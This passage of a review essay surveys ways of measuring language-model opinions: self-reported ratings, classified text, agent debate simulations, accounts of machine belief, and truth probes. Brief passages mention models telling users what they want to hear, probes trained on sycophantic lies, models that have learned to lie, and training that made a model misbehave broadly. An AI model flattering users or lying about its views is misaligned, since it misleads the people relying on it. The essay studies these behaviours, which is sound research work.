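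Asking a model a question changes its internal activity as it answers, even if the question isn't kept in the conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight open models in 100 conversations each. They trained probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how happy, interested, focused or impulsive its state is. Asking the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its reading after the next ordinary message. Asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Where the rating was significantly related to the probe's reading, it tracked the reading after the question much better (14% of the variance explained) than the reading before it (2%).

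The study used small models rating moods, so its numbers may not carry over to political opinions, but its procedure works for any rating. The researchers asked each question in a side branch and then continued the original conversation without it, so no rating could influence a later turn. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software design that keeps survey questions separate from the agents' memory and personas. With such a design, a researcher can run the same simulation several times with the ratings stored and several times without, to see whether storing them changes the outcome.

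An agent can also copy its rating from its persona, just as the agents in the 2023 study repeated their personas' labels in their paragraphs. The ratings in the experiment by Okada and colleagues matched the assigned personalities well, which is useful for checking that a model has understood its role. But after ten rounds of debate, a rating of −2 might reflect the debate or just the persona in the first paragraph of the prompt. Describing the starting opinion through the person's experiences, without using the scale's words, would make copying harder.

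Finally, agents may use the scale differently, especially if they run on different language models. If two agents are equally confident but only one reserves +2 for complete certainty, their ratings may differ even when their opinions don't. The steps on the scale may also be unequal. Wachter and colleagues used a statistical model that lets the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" vary by question, whereas most simulations subtract the numbers as if all steps were the same size. Having every agent rate the same few reference posts would reveal some of these differences.

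### What self-reports do well, and what averaging can fix

Self-reports also have advantages. The researcher doesn't need to choose, check and correct a second model. The question contains the exact statement to be rated, so the researcher doesn't have to guess whether a complaint about governments is also a view on global warming, although the model can still misread a negated statement. Agents can also give a rating on a topic they would never mention on their own.

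Ratings are also cheap. Braun paid $12.38 for roughly 38,000 answers from GPT-4o. Researchers can therefore ask the same question many times and in many wordings, which removes much of the random error. A simple model of a single rating is:

rating = position + constant bias + effect of this wording + random variation

Suppose a researcher can collect at most 100 ratings of a model's position on some claim. The model's position is +0.5, but a tendency to agree adds 0.4 to every rating. The effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.6, and repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.8. With J wordings and K answers to each, the standard error of the average rating is √(0.6²/J + 0.8²/(J·K)).

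| Wordings × answers to each | Random error | Constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 5 × 20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Asking one question 100 times mostly measures the peculiarities of that question. Spreading those 100 ratings over 20 wordings cuts the random error by about three quarters. But the average still approaches 0.9 instead of the correct value of 0.5, and the smaller error makes the wrong answer look more certain.

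To remove the bias, the researcher can also ask the model to rate the negated claim. The model's position on that claim is −0.5, but its tendency to agree still adds 0.4, so the rating is −0.1. Half the difference between the two ratings is (0.9 − (−0.1))/2 = 0.5, the model's position on the original claim, and half their sum is 0.4, the bias.

Taking half the difference between the ratings of a claim and its opposite doesn't remove the 0.4 if it comes from social desirability. The model then leans towards the respectable side of the issue however the researcher phrases the claim, so the two ratings are 0.9 and −0.9. These ratings are consistent with each other, but half their difference is still 0.9. To detect this bias, researchers need a different kind of comparison, such as asking the model to choose between two equally respectable claims.

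## Comparisons of classified text with self-reported ratings

Since 2024, several studies have compared classified text with self-reported choices or ratings from the same models on the same topics. They mostly found large disagreements between the two. But most also changed something besides the measure, for example by asking the model for its own view in one prompt and telling it to write as a social media bot in the other.

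### The same statements, with and without options

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models. Ten used prompts that pushed the model to pick an option.

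When models weren't forced to choose an option, they often didn't. The most compliant of ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, chose a valid option for about three quarters of the statements, and four of the models never did. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only six were refusals. A forced choice records all of these as agreement or disagreement.

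They then compared forced choices with free text from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, using ten wordings of each prompt. The free-text prompts asked the model to take a clear stance on the statement in, for example, a blog post or a podcast contribution. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in forced choices but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23 statements. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing in forced choices to mostly agreeing in free text on any statement.

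Classifier errors can't explain this. Two authors labelled 200 of the texts, and GPT-4's labels were right for 99% of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's. The task was unusually easy because the models had been told to take a clear stance, and GPT-4 only had to recognise its direction.

Random instability is also an unlikely explanation, because random changes should have gone both ways. Instability was common, though, and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements across the ten multiple-choice wordings. The models probably tended to agree with statements in a questionnaire, to argue against them in essays, or both. Of the 200 hand-labelled texts, 79% disagreed with the statement. Adding the negation of each statement would have helped to measure these tendencies.

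This also affects how the test places a model politically. About two thirds of the changed answers on economic statements moved the models' scores to the right. However, if a model disagrees more often, its score will move in whichever direction the test's wording favours, even if its politics stay the same.

Newer models show a similar gap. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the US, the UK and Australia. The models answered on a five-point scale and in free text. Three of the ten then scored all the free-text answers on the same scale. For the seven models with downloadable weights, the two scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases.

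Some of that disagreement comes from errors in the scoring. On 200 of the free-text answers, the median of the three scores correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings and fell on the same side as them in 80.5% of cases. If people's ratings were correct and the scoring errors were unrelated to the models' choices, the correlation without those errors would be roughly 0.58/0.85, or 0.68, so better classifiers would have removed only part of the disagreement.

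The study mainly tested whether political wording, such as "undocumented migrants" instead of "illegal immigrants", changes a model's answer. Both measures showed all ten models shifting towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Among the seven open-weight models, however, changing the vocabulary reversed the model's position in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of free-text pairs. The size of that difference depends heavily on the classifier, because the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used just one of the three scoring models.

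The scoring models also agreed with one another much less on text by the three commercial models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Any two scoring models put an answer in the same category (for, against or neutral) in 40% to 58% of cases, compared with 70% to 78% for text by the open-weight models. The human check included only text by open-weight models, so it doesn't show which scores for the commercial models' text were right.

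### Replies to politicians

Osman and colleagues replaced questionnaire statements with real political posts. Their benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from governing and opposition groups in 23 countries. The model responds to each post in seven ways. Five are answers to multiple-choice questions about whether the model is aligned with the post's viewpoint, favours it, finds it compatible with its usual responses, agrees with it or supports it. The other options for each question are the opposite answer, a neutral answer and "not sure".

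In the other two prompts, the model writes a reply to the politician or a comment to publish above the quoted post. Gemma-3-27B reads the post and the model's text, then labels the text as support, opposition, neutral or not sure.

The researchers compared these methods on 2,000 cases from the smaller model Gemma-3-12B. They kept the 1,460 cases where at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, so the results exclude posts on which the model's choices were unstable.

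| Methods compared | Cases in agreement | Share of 1,460 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and reply | 873 | 59.8% |
| Choices and comment | 809 | 55.4% |
| Reply and comment | 1,107 | 75.8% |
| All three | 714 | 48.9% |

The paper attributes the 75.8% agreement to choices and comments, but the sentence before it gives 55.4% for that pair. Replies and comments are the only pair without a figure, so the 75.8% almost certainly belongs to them. Their prompts are also nearly identical, so it would be odd if they agreed less than the other pairs.

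Classifier errors could account for some of the disagreement between the classified text and the self-reported ratings. Two annotators checked Gemma-3-27B's labels for 35 replies and 35 comments by seven models, and a third settled their disagreements. They accepted 31 of the reply labels and 28 of the comment labels. The 95% intervals for accuracy are wide, at about 74% to 95% for replies and 64% to 90% for comments. The true accuracy may also be lower, because the annotators could see the label they were judging.

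If those error rates also apply to the 1,460 cases, wrong labels can explain at most 11 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement between choices and replies, and at most 20 of the 45 points between choices and comments. But wrong labels could explain all of the disagreement between replies and comments. Even if the model always took the same stance in both, both labels would be correct only about 71% of the time if the errors were independent.

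Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. The multiple-choice prompts allowed a neutral answer, which Gemma-3-12B chose about 22% of the time. The prompts for replies and comments assigned it the role of a social media bot and required it to express a clear opinion. A model that follows both sets of instructions will often choose "neutral" and then write something that supports or opposes the post. Osman and colleagues don't report how many mismatches were of this kind and how many were between support and opposition, which would be much more serious.

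They inspected 30 disagreements by hand, chosen to cover the six most common patterns. Each disagreement had three answers, counting the five choices as one, for a total of 90. Only three of the classifier's labels were wrong, while 22 answers expressed weak agreement or disagreement. Ten answers missed the post's main point, nine said there was too little information, and five, all multiple-choice, were refusals.

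One post promised "A Britain that is better off" under Labour. In the multiple-choice format, Gemma-3-12B chose "neutral" because the post contained no specific policies. In its reply to the post, the model called this a bold promise and said that voters would want to hear the details. The annotators decided that the classifier had mislabelled this reply, an understandable error. Another post demanded that Spain leave NATO. The model replied that it understood the concern, but that abandoning partnerships was "not necessarily the answer". The model was disagreeing, though a reader could reasonably call its reply neutral.

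The annotators found classifier errors in 3 of 60 labels in this inspection, compared with 11 of 70 in the earlier check. This is puzzling because wrong labels create disagreements, so they should be more common among disagreements than in a random sample. The samples are small and cover different models, so the difference may be due to chance, but it weakens the paper's conclusion that classifier errors explain only a small part of the disagreement.

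The classifier also strongly influences the benchmark's final results. Osman and colleagues count a stance as consistent if at least two of the three methods share it and no method gives the opposite one. If the model chooses "neutral" but the classifier labels both its reply and its comment as support, the case counts as support.

### Public posts and private ratings

In a simulation, the choice of measure can change the conclusion about a whole group. *DEBATE* shows this most clearly. Chuang and colleagues had agents imitate people's group discussions, and each agent started with a participant's description and initial opinion. GPT-5-mini classified the public posts, while people and agents rated their own private opinions.

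The table below shows how much the standard deviation of opinions within a group fell during the discussion. A larger number means the group converged more. The study used two test sets, one with 104 topics and one with 32.

| Group members | Posts, 104 topics | Ratings, 104 topics | Posts, 32 topics | Ratings, 32 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
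| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

People converged about equally by both measures, but the agents always converged more in their ratings than in their posts. On the set with 32 topics, Llama-3.1-8B's public posts converged about as much as people's did, but its private ratings converged almost six times as much. These agents therefore look realistic only when measured by their posts.

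The ratings may show more convergence than the posts because the classifier missed some of it or because the agents exaggerated it in their ratings. The difference in audience could also contribute, since an agent writes a post for a stranger to read, while nobody else in the group sees its rating. Huang and colleagues classified private answers and public messages using the same measure and still found a large gap between them.

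The timing also differs. In each of the three rounds, members write a post before they chat with a partner. The third post comes after two chats but the final rating comes after three, which gives the ratings more opportunity to converge.

The wording of the question may also contribute. The rating prompt begins with "Based on your previous discussions", which could suggest to an agent that the discussions should have influenced its opinion. The agent may be less likely to announce a change of mind in a post, especially when its earlier posts are still in its prompt.

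Chuang and colleagues checked the classifier fairly thoroughly. Its labels matched people's about 90% of the time on a large sample, but this figure may be a little high because the researchers also used the sample to improve the classifier's prompt. On 400 other messages, two people's labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Labels from a second classifier, Gemini 3 Pro, correlated strongly with the first classifier's.

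The most useful check is a set of 20 groups that people labelled by hand. In those groups, the spread among Llama-3.1-8B agents fell by 0.24 in posts and 0.33 in private opinions, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 among people. Errors by GPT-5-mini therefore can't explain the whole gap between the agents' posts and private opinions. The paper describes both of the agents' figures as human-labelled. If this means that annotators also labelled the agents' written private answers, the gap remains when people measure posts and private opinions in the same way, and the occasion or the timing is more likely to be the cause.

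However, the gap changes with temperature and training. In an additional test with Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0, the spread fell by 0.30 in posts and 0.33 in ratings. At temperature 1, which makes the output more random, it fell by 0.41 in posts and only 0.27 in ratings. Training on the human discussions also made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B converge more in their posts than in their ratings on the set with 104 topics. The original figures therefore don't show that private ratings generally exaggerate convergence.

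The existing data would allow a cleaner comparison if a classifier rated the written reason that each agent gave with its final rating. The reason and the rating have the same audience and timing, so any difference between the classifier's rating and the agent's own would come from the method of measurement. Asking the agents to rate the stance of their third post would allow the same comparison for public text.

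### Two debate simulations with different results

People who discuss politics with like-minded others often become more extreme, an effect known as an echo chamber. Two studies tested whether language-model agents do the same, one using self-reported ratings and the other a classifier, and reached different conclusions.

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, each with its own background story, to debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated the severity of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these questions and answers out of the conversation history. When two agents with the same politics debated each other, they became more moderate instead of more extreme, whether or not a third agent, described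 only as "You are an American", took part.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) considered using self-reports but chose to have Mistral 7B rate each debate contribution from 1 to 7. They cited the 2023 simulation study for the "greater reliability and objectivity" of this method, but the study's only support for that claim is one sentence in an appendix. They also argued that self-assessment can amplify a model's biases, and cited a comparison of judge models in which only GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B agreed with people better than Mistral 7B did.

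The results of Bandaru and colleagues contradict the earlier ones less than their conclusion suggests. When two Republicans or two Democrats debated alone, opinions rarely intensified in this study either, so a classifier and self-reported ratings led to the same answer for these debates. The results disagree only when a neutral agent joins. Opinions intensified in three of the eight such settings (four topics for each party): illegal immigration for Republicans, and gun violence and abortion for Democrats.

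The choice of measure could have caused this difference, but so could many other features of the studies. Taubenfeld and colleagues mainly used a version of GPT-3.5, with similar results from Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, while Bandaru and colleagues used Llama 3.2 for their echo-chamber debates. Bandaru and colleagues also told the partisan agents to influence the neutral one, and told the neutral agent to listen to both sides. Two Democrats trying to win over a listener may write more forcefully each round without changing their opinions. A classifier would detect the more forceful language, but a private rating might not show any change.

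The numbers also measure different opinions. On guns, one study measured how severe a problem the agent considers gun violence, and the other measured how strongly it agrees that the US should adopt strict gun control laws. An agent can think that gun violence is a terrible problem and still oppose those laws, so a moderate rating on one question and an extreme score on the other wouldn't contradict each other.

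Neither study properly validated its scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues based their rating questions on a survey of people and read many of the debates, but they acknowledge that the ratings may not fully reflect how the agents talk, and that they did no systematic human evaluation. They do have some indirect evidence for the ratings, which moved in the expected direction when they retrained Mistral 7B on text with Republican views. This shows that the ratings respond to a large change in the model, but not that they track small changes during a debate.

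Bandaru and colleagues had people check a different task. Before the debates, Mistral 7B judged whether about 1,250 interview answers matched the agents' assigned politics and gender. The researchers reviewed a random 10% of those judgements and every answer it had marked as not matching. They report no such check for the scores from 1 to 7, on which all their findings about echo chambers depend. The 2023 study can't validate those scores, because it used a different classifier on text from different models.

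Such scores are easy to misread. Bandaru and colleagues infer from male Republican agents' higher scores that they "more strongly supported abortion" than female ones. But the classifier rated agreement with a *ban* on partial-birth abortion, so the higher scores mean stronger opposition.

Researchers could use one set of debates to test whether the choice of measure affects the result. After each contribution, they could ask the agent for a rating in a separate branch of the conversation and have a classifier rate the contribution on the same scale and for the same statement. If the classifier's scores became more extreme while the agent's ratings stayed the same, the two studies could both be right about what they measured.

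### When the answer format changes the discussion

In all the studies so far, the researchers could in principle have added the other measure without affecting the agents. This isn't possible if the agents exchange their answers, because the format of the answers then determines what the agents read next.

In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) had 18 agents without personas, running on Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B, decide how much funding an item should get. In each of 90 rounds, two random agents read each other's opinion and updated their own. In the free-form version, they wrote how much funding the item should receive and why. In the fixed-option version, they chose one of three ready-made statements in favour of full, partial or no funding.

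With fixed options, the agents mostly reached a consensus on partial funding, while free-form opinions ended up more diverse. The difference was largest when the item was "destructive bombs". In the free-form version, Llama 3 agents that started evenly divided between the three positions ended, on average, with 66% in favour of partial funding and 33% against any funding. When 16 of the 18 agents started in favour of full funding, 83% ended up against any funding. With fixed options, making the item harmful did not lead any agents to end up against funding it.

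This is weaker evidence that multiple choice hides a model's moral objections than it looks, because the options came with reasons attached. To choose "no funding", an agent had to endorse a statement that a competing item, called "Thing B", deserved all the money. An agent that objected to bombs because they kill people could not choose a statement that said so. "No funding, because this item is harmful" would have been an easy option to add, and might have changed the result.

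Cisneros-Velarde counted free-form answers that named no amount as "no funding". For a neutral item called "Thing A", 91% of Mistral agents ended in that category after an even initial split, mostly because they hadn't specified any funding. A reader who saw only the percentages could mistake these noncommittal answers for opposition.

Even with better options and categories, this experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the measure, because the format also changes what the agents read. In the fixed-option version, an agent's choice becomes a standard sentence that its next partner reads. In the free-form version, the partner reads a new argument, which may propose a compromise or raise an ethical concern. After 90 rounds, the groups have had different discussions. The result is useful for designing simulations because it shows that limiting agents to a few positions can produce an artificial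 consensus, but it doesn't show which format better represents an opinion the model already has.

### How far the measures differ

The sizes of these disagreements can't be ranked, because the studies used different scales and counted different things. The small comparison in *Beyond One-Way Influence* comes closest to isolating the effect of the measurement method, because GPT-4o rated its own view and wrote an argument about the same conversation. Its rating differed from the majority label of its argument in 34% of cases, not far below the 40% and 45% in WorldPOLL, where the occasion and the instructions also changed. But the rating and the label had to match exactly on a five-option scale, so many of the mismatches may have been a single step.

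| Study | The two measures | Same occasion? | Size of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | Five-point self-ratings; majority labels of written arguments | Yes | 34% of 50 cases |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Five-point choices; free-text answers scored by three models | Mostly, but some questions differed in form | Correlation of 0.58; different sides in 29.4% of cases |
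| Röttger and colleagues | Forced choices; classified blog posts and similar texts | Partly, as the texts had imagined settings | Majority answer reversed on 19 and 23 of 62 statements |
| Osman and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers; classified replies and comments | No | 40% for replies and 45% for comments |
| Chuang and colleagues, *DEBATE* | Private ratings; classified public posts | No | Spread among Llama-3.1-8B agents fell by 0.34 in ratings and 0.18 in posts |
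| Taubenfeld and colleagues; Bandaru and colleagues | Self-ratings of a problem's severity; classified debate contributions | No, these were separate experiments | Different conclusions when a neutral agent was present, in three of eight settings |
| Cisneros-Velarde | Fixed funding options; free-form opinions | Same task, but the format changed the discussion | For "destructive bombs", no shift to "no funding" with fixed options; 33% to 83% ended there in two free-form settings |

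## What it means for a language model to hold an opinion

When a model's rating of its own view differs from its written argument, calling either one wrong assumes that the model has an opinion that both should reflect. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have opinions, and which measurements count as evidence of one depends on the account of belief.

Whether to support a wealth tax, a yearly tax on what people own, is a useful example because the question has no agreed right answer. Support for the tax is also more than a belief, since it usually combines predictions, such as how much money the tax would raise, with a judgement about what is fair. Most of the philosophical work concerns belief, so it applies better to the predictions than to the judgement.

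### Three accounts of belief

On a *behavioural* account, a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), Ward, Yang and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. They asked models, for example, whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third has incoherent beliefs.

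On this account, self-reported ratings and classified answers to direct questions both count as evidence, if the researcher asks often enough to show that the model is consistent. But a model that always says it supports a wealth tax would count as a supporter even if it always advised against one when helping with a budget. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering gives only a narrow view of a model's beliefs.

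On an *interpretationist* account, a model believes a claim if its behaviour is what one would expect from a rational agent with that belief and certain desires. The account requires no particular mechanism inside the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes an interpretationist definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, and tests whether a single *latent belief*, an unobserved degree of belief, can explain a model's answers to many different prompts. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology needs them to explain the data.

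An interpretationist would treat one rating or one classified post as a single data point. They would also collect the model's essays, replies and budget recommendations, and check whether attributing one position on the tax to the model predicts them all. They would consider the model's desires as well as its opinions. If a model praises the tax to supporters and criticises it to opponents, a tendency to please users explains this better than any opinion about taxation.

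People who doubt that this amounts to real belief can use Chalmers's more cautious term, "quasi-belief". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he attributes quasi-beliefs to models and defines them much as interpretationists define beliefs, but leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

On a *representational* account, a belief is an internal state that stands for a claim and guides what the model does, so what the model says is only indirect evidence of its beliefs. For agents with a written memory, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that the best candidates for beliefs are sentences in that memory, which are easier to examine. In the 2023 simulation, this would make the stored paragraphs part of the agents' beliefs instead of reports about them. But cumulative memory kept an agent's old opinions along with its new ones, so a researcher would still have to find out which ones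 the agent acted on.

### Four criteria and a wealth tax

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like internal state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. All four are harder to apply to a contested opinion than to a fact.

*Accuracy* means that the state mostly separates true claims from false ones on subjects the model should know about. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Testing accuracy requires claims with known answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude ones such as "humans have free will". They would also have to exclude the claim that a country should introduce a wealth tax. A researcher could still test the state on settled claims, such as "Norway taxes wealth", and then see how it responds to the contested one.

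However, other properties coincide with truth on settled claims, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Which of these the state tracks makes little difference for the claim about Norway, but it matters a great deal for the contested claim, because a state that tracks majority belief would give the researcher an estimate of public opinion instead of the model's opinion.

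*Coherence* can be tested without knowing the right answer. If the state indicates strong belief in a claim, it should indicate strong disbelief in the claim's negation, and rewording the claim shouldn't change the result. The state should also be consistent for combinations of claims. But support for a policy doesn't follow all the rules of belief. Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone, yet somebody can sensibly prefer a wealth tax combined with a cut in income tax to a wealth tax alone. Coherence also doesn't show whose opinion the state represents, since a consistent representation of a left-wing party's views could pass every test.

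*Uniformity* means that researchers can read the state in the same way on every subject. Reading the model's opinion on the wealth tax depends heavily on this criterion, because researchers can check the reading only on other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark, who study how models represent truth, found cases where the internal signal differed between positive and negative statements about cities ("is in" and "is not in"). If negation can change the signal, a change of subject from geography to tax policy could too.

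*Use* means that the model relies on the state when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the state. In one hypothetical example, a model advises somebody going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher reverses the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the advice should get worse. For an opinion about a wealth tax, nobody can say which advice is worse, so the researcher can only check whether the advice changes in the expected direction. Whether it does also depends on the model's goals, because a model that aims to present both sides equally might write the same essay whatever its opinion.

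### Truth, likely text and role-play

An internal state can represent the world without being a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that belief, unlike other such states, has truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but is mistaken if they believe it.

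Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. The function of its internal states at this stage is to improve those predictions. A false picture of the world would serve that function if it predicted the text better, so by this argument the states aren't beliefs. Later training can change that if people rate the model's answers and developers reward the truthful ones, because the states' function then includes representing the world truthfully. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained in this way may well have beliefs, though they note that raters can only reward what they consider true.

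This qualification matters more for a question about a wealth tax than for one about the capital of France. If raters disagree about the tax, or developers reward balanced answers, training on that question doesn't aim at truth. A model could then have beliefs about capitals but only habits of wording about the tax, unless a general aim at truth carries over from settled questions to contested ones. Hofweber and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it seems consistent with their argument.

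They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim p, based on its answers to the question "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose a model agrees 12% of the time that a country should tax wealth, disagrees 8% of the time, and otherwise replies that opinions differ. Its credence is 0.6, the share of agreement among answers that take a side, although it avoids the question 80% of the time. Restricting a self-reported rating to valid options also leaves out the answers that avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief" and say that the method fails for models that have learned to lie.

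The formula allows a model's credences to be incoherent. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.6 in a claim and also 0.6 in its negation. One standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Whichever claim is true, this model scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A credence of 0.5 in each would score 0.50, which is more accurate because lower scores are better. If a model's credences are meant to be accurate, they should therefore be coherent. But this argument assumes that one of the two claims is true, and some philosophers deny that claims about what a country should do are true or false.

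Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, once wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and didn't mean that systems built on language models can never have beliefs. A chatbot can't walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and report back, and he considers such situations the original setting for the word. As developers add cameras, web search and robot bodies, people can use the word with fewer caveats.

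The pot example is less convincing for opinions about a wealth tax, because people also form those mostly by reading and talking. An agent that looks up how much money such a tax raised and then changes its advice is already fairly close to what Shanahan describes.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that knowing a system's goal isn't enough to infer how it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, but humans still came to track the truth in some areas. Likewise, a model may track the truth because this helps it predict text. This argument works well for facts such as which city is a country's capital. But people have written both for and against wealth taxes, and information about a writer's opinion helps predict the next sentence of their article. Representing many people's opinions of the tax therefore helps a model predict text, but forming its own opinion may not.

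Another sceptical view, "bibliotechnism", treats language models as a cultural technology like the printing press. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from human text. On this view, a model's paragraph in favour of the tax would pass on other people's opinions, though a classifier could still rate its stance correctly. But they also argue that bibliotechnism cannot easily explain cases where models seem to refer to new things.

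### Looking inside with a probe

On the representational account, researchers need a measure that doesn't rely on the model's own words. The usual one is a *probe*, the tool that Martorell and Bianchi used to estimate models' moods from their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran true and false statements through four models and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. They then trained probes of this form:

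P(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations with their average subtracted, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a "truth direction", and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. Unlike an opinion classifier, which takes text as input, the probe uses only the activations.

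Probes work well in some areas. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and could use probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they edited the activations to turn a black piece white, the network's moves suited the edited board. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers such interventions stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because activations can correlate with a fact that the model doesn't use.

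Some early truth probes classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that this fell to between 40% and 60% when they added simple negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Marks and Tegmark, quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), suggested that such probes may find "not truth, but other features that correlate with truth".

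Poulis and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4, but on negated statements, those from layers 4 to 10 got almost everything backwards. They were probably detecting whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction that separated true statements from false ones, so probe results depend on the prompt too.

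Recent studies disagree about how general these directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that different tasks have directions at right angles to one another, which would make a probe trained on one task useless on another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) attributes models' internal signals of truth to superficial resemblance. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the others. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not, but training on all the datasets together produced a probe that worked on all of them. So a general direction can exist even if training on a narrow set of examples doesn't find it.

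None of these methods reliably measures a model's opinion of a wealth tax. Training a truth probe requires labelled examples, and nobody can label the claim that a country should have such a tax as true or false. Researchers could train the probe on settled facts and hope that it also works on opinions. They could also train it on the model's stated opinions, but then it would mostly predict self-reports. Chalmers adds that probing doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals, and support for a tax is partly a goal.

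### The weights, the conversation or the character

Probes can help show whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters. The researchers tested it on false claims that each character would have believed. One claim for Charles Darwin was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

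A prompt alone made the model identify itself as the character every time, but it barely changed the probe's readings. Further training on 300 answers in the character's voice raised the readings for the false claims by only 0.05. When the researchers then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model maintained such claims in only 14% of cases. The roles did raise the readings for false claims that fitted the character, relative to those for other false claims.

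Two more intensive kinds of training had larger effects.

| Training | Rise in the probe's reading | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14% |
| The character's values and descriptions of itself | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that made the model misbehave broadly | 0.28 | 56% |

The model trained on a character's values behaved at least as committedly as the broadly harmful one, but its probe readings rose less than half as much. The two are therefore similar on a behavioural account of opinion but not on a representational one. The comparison is rough because the models defended different claims, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also tested facts on which modern sources agree. A persona's opinion of a wealth tax might change the model's internal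 representations more, because there is less settled knowledge to override.

If an agent playing Maya Jackson denies global warming while the model's internal signals hardly change, the character and the model seem to hold different opinions. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the possible opinion holders that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy that may be spread over several machines, and the thread of processing behind one conversation. Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. Goldstein also treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, and thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

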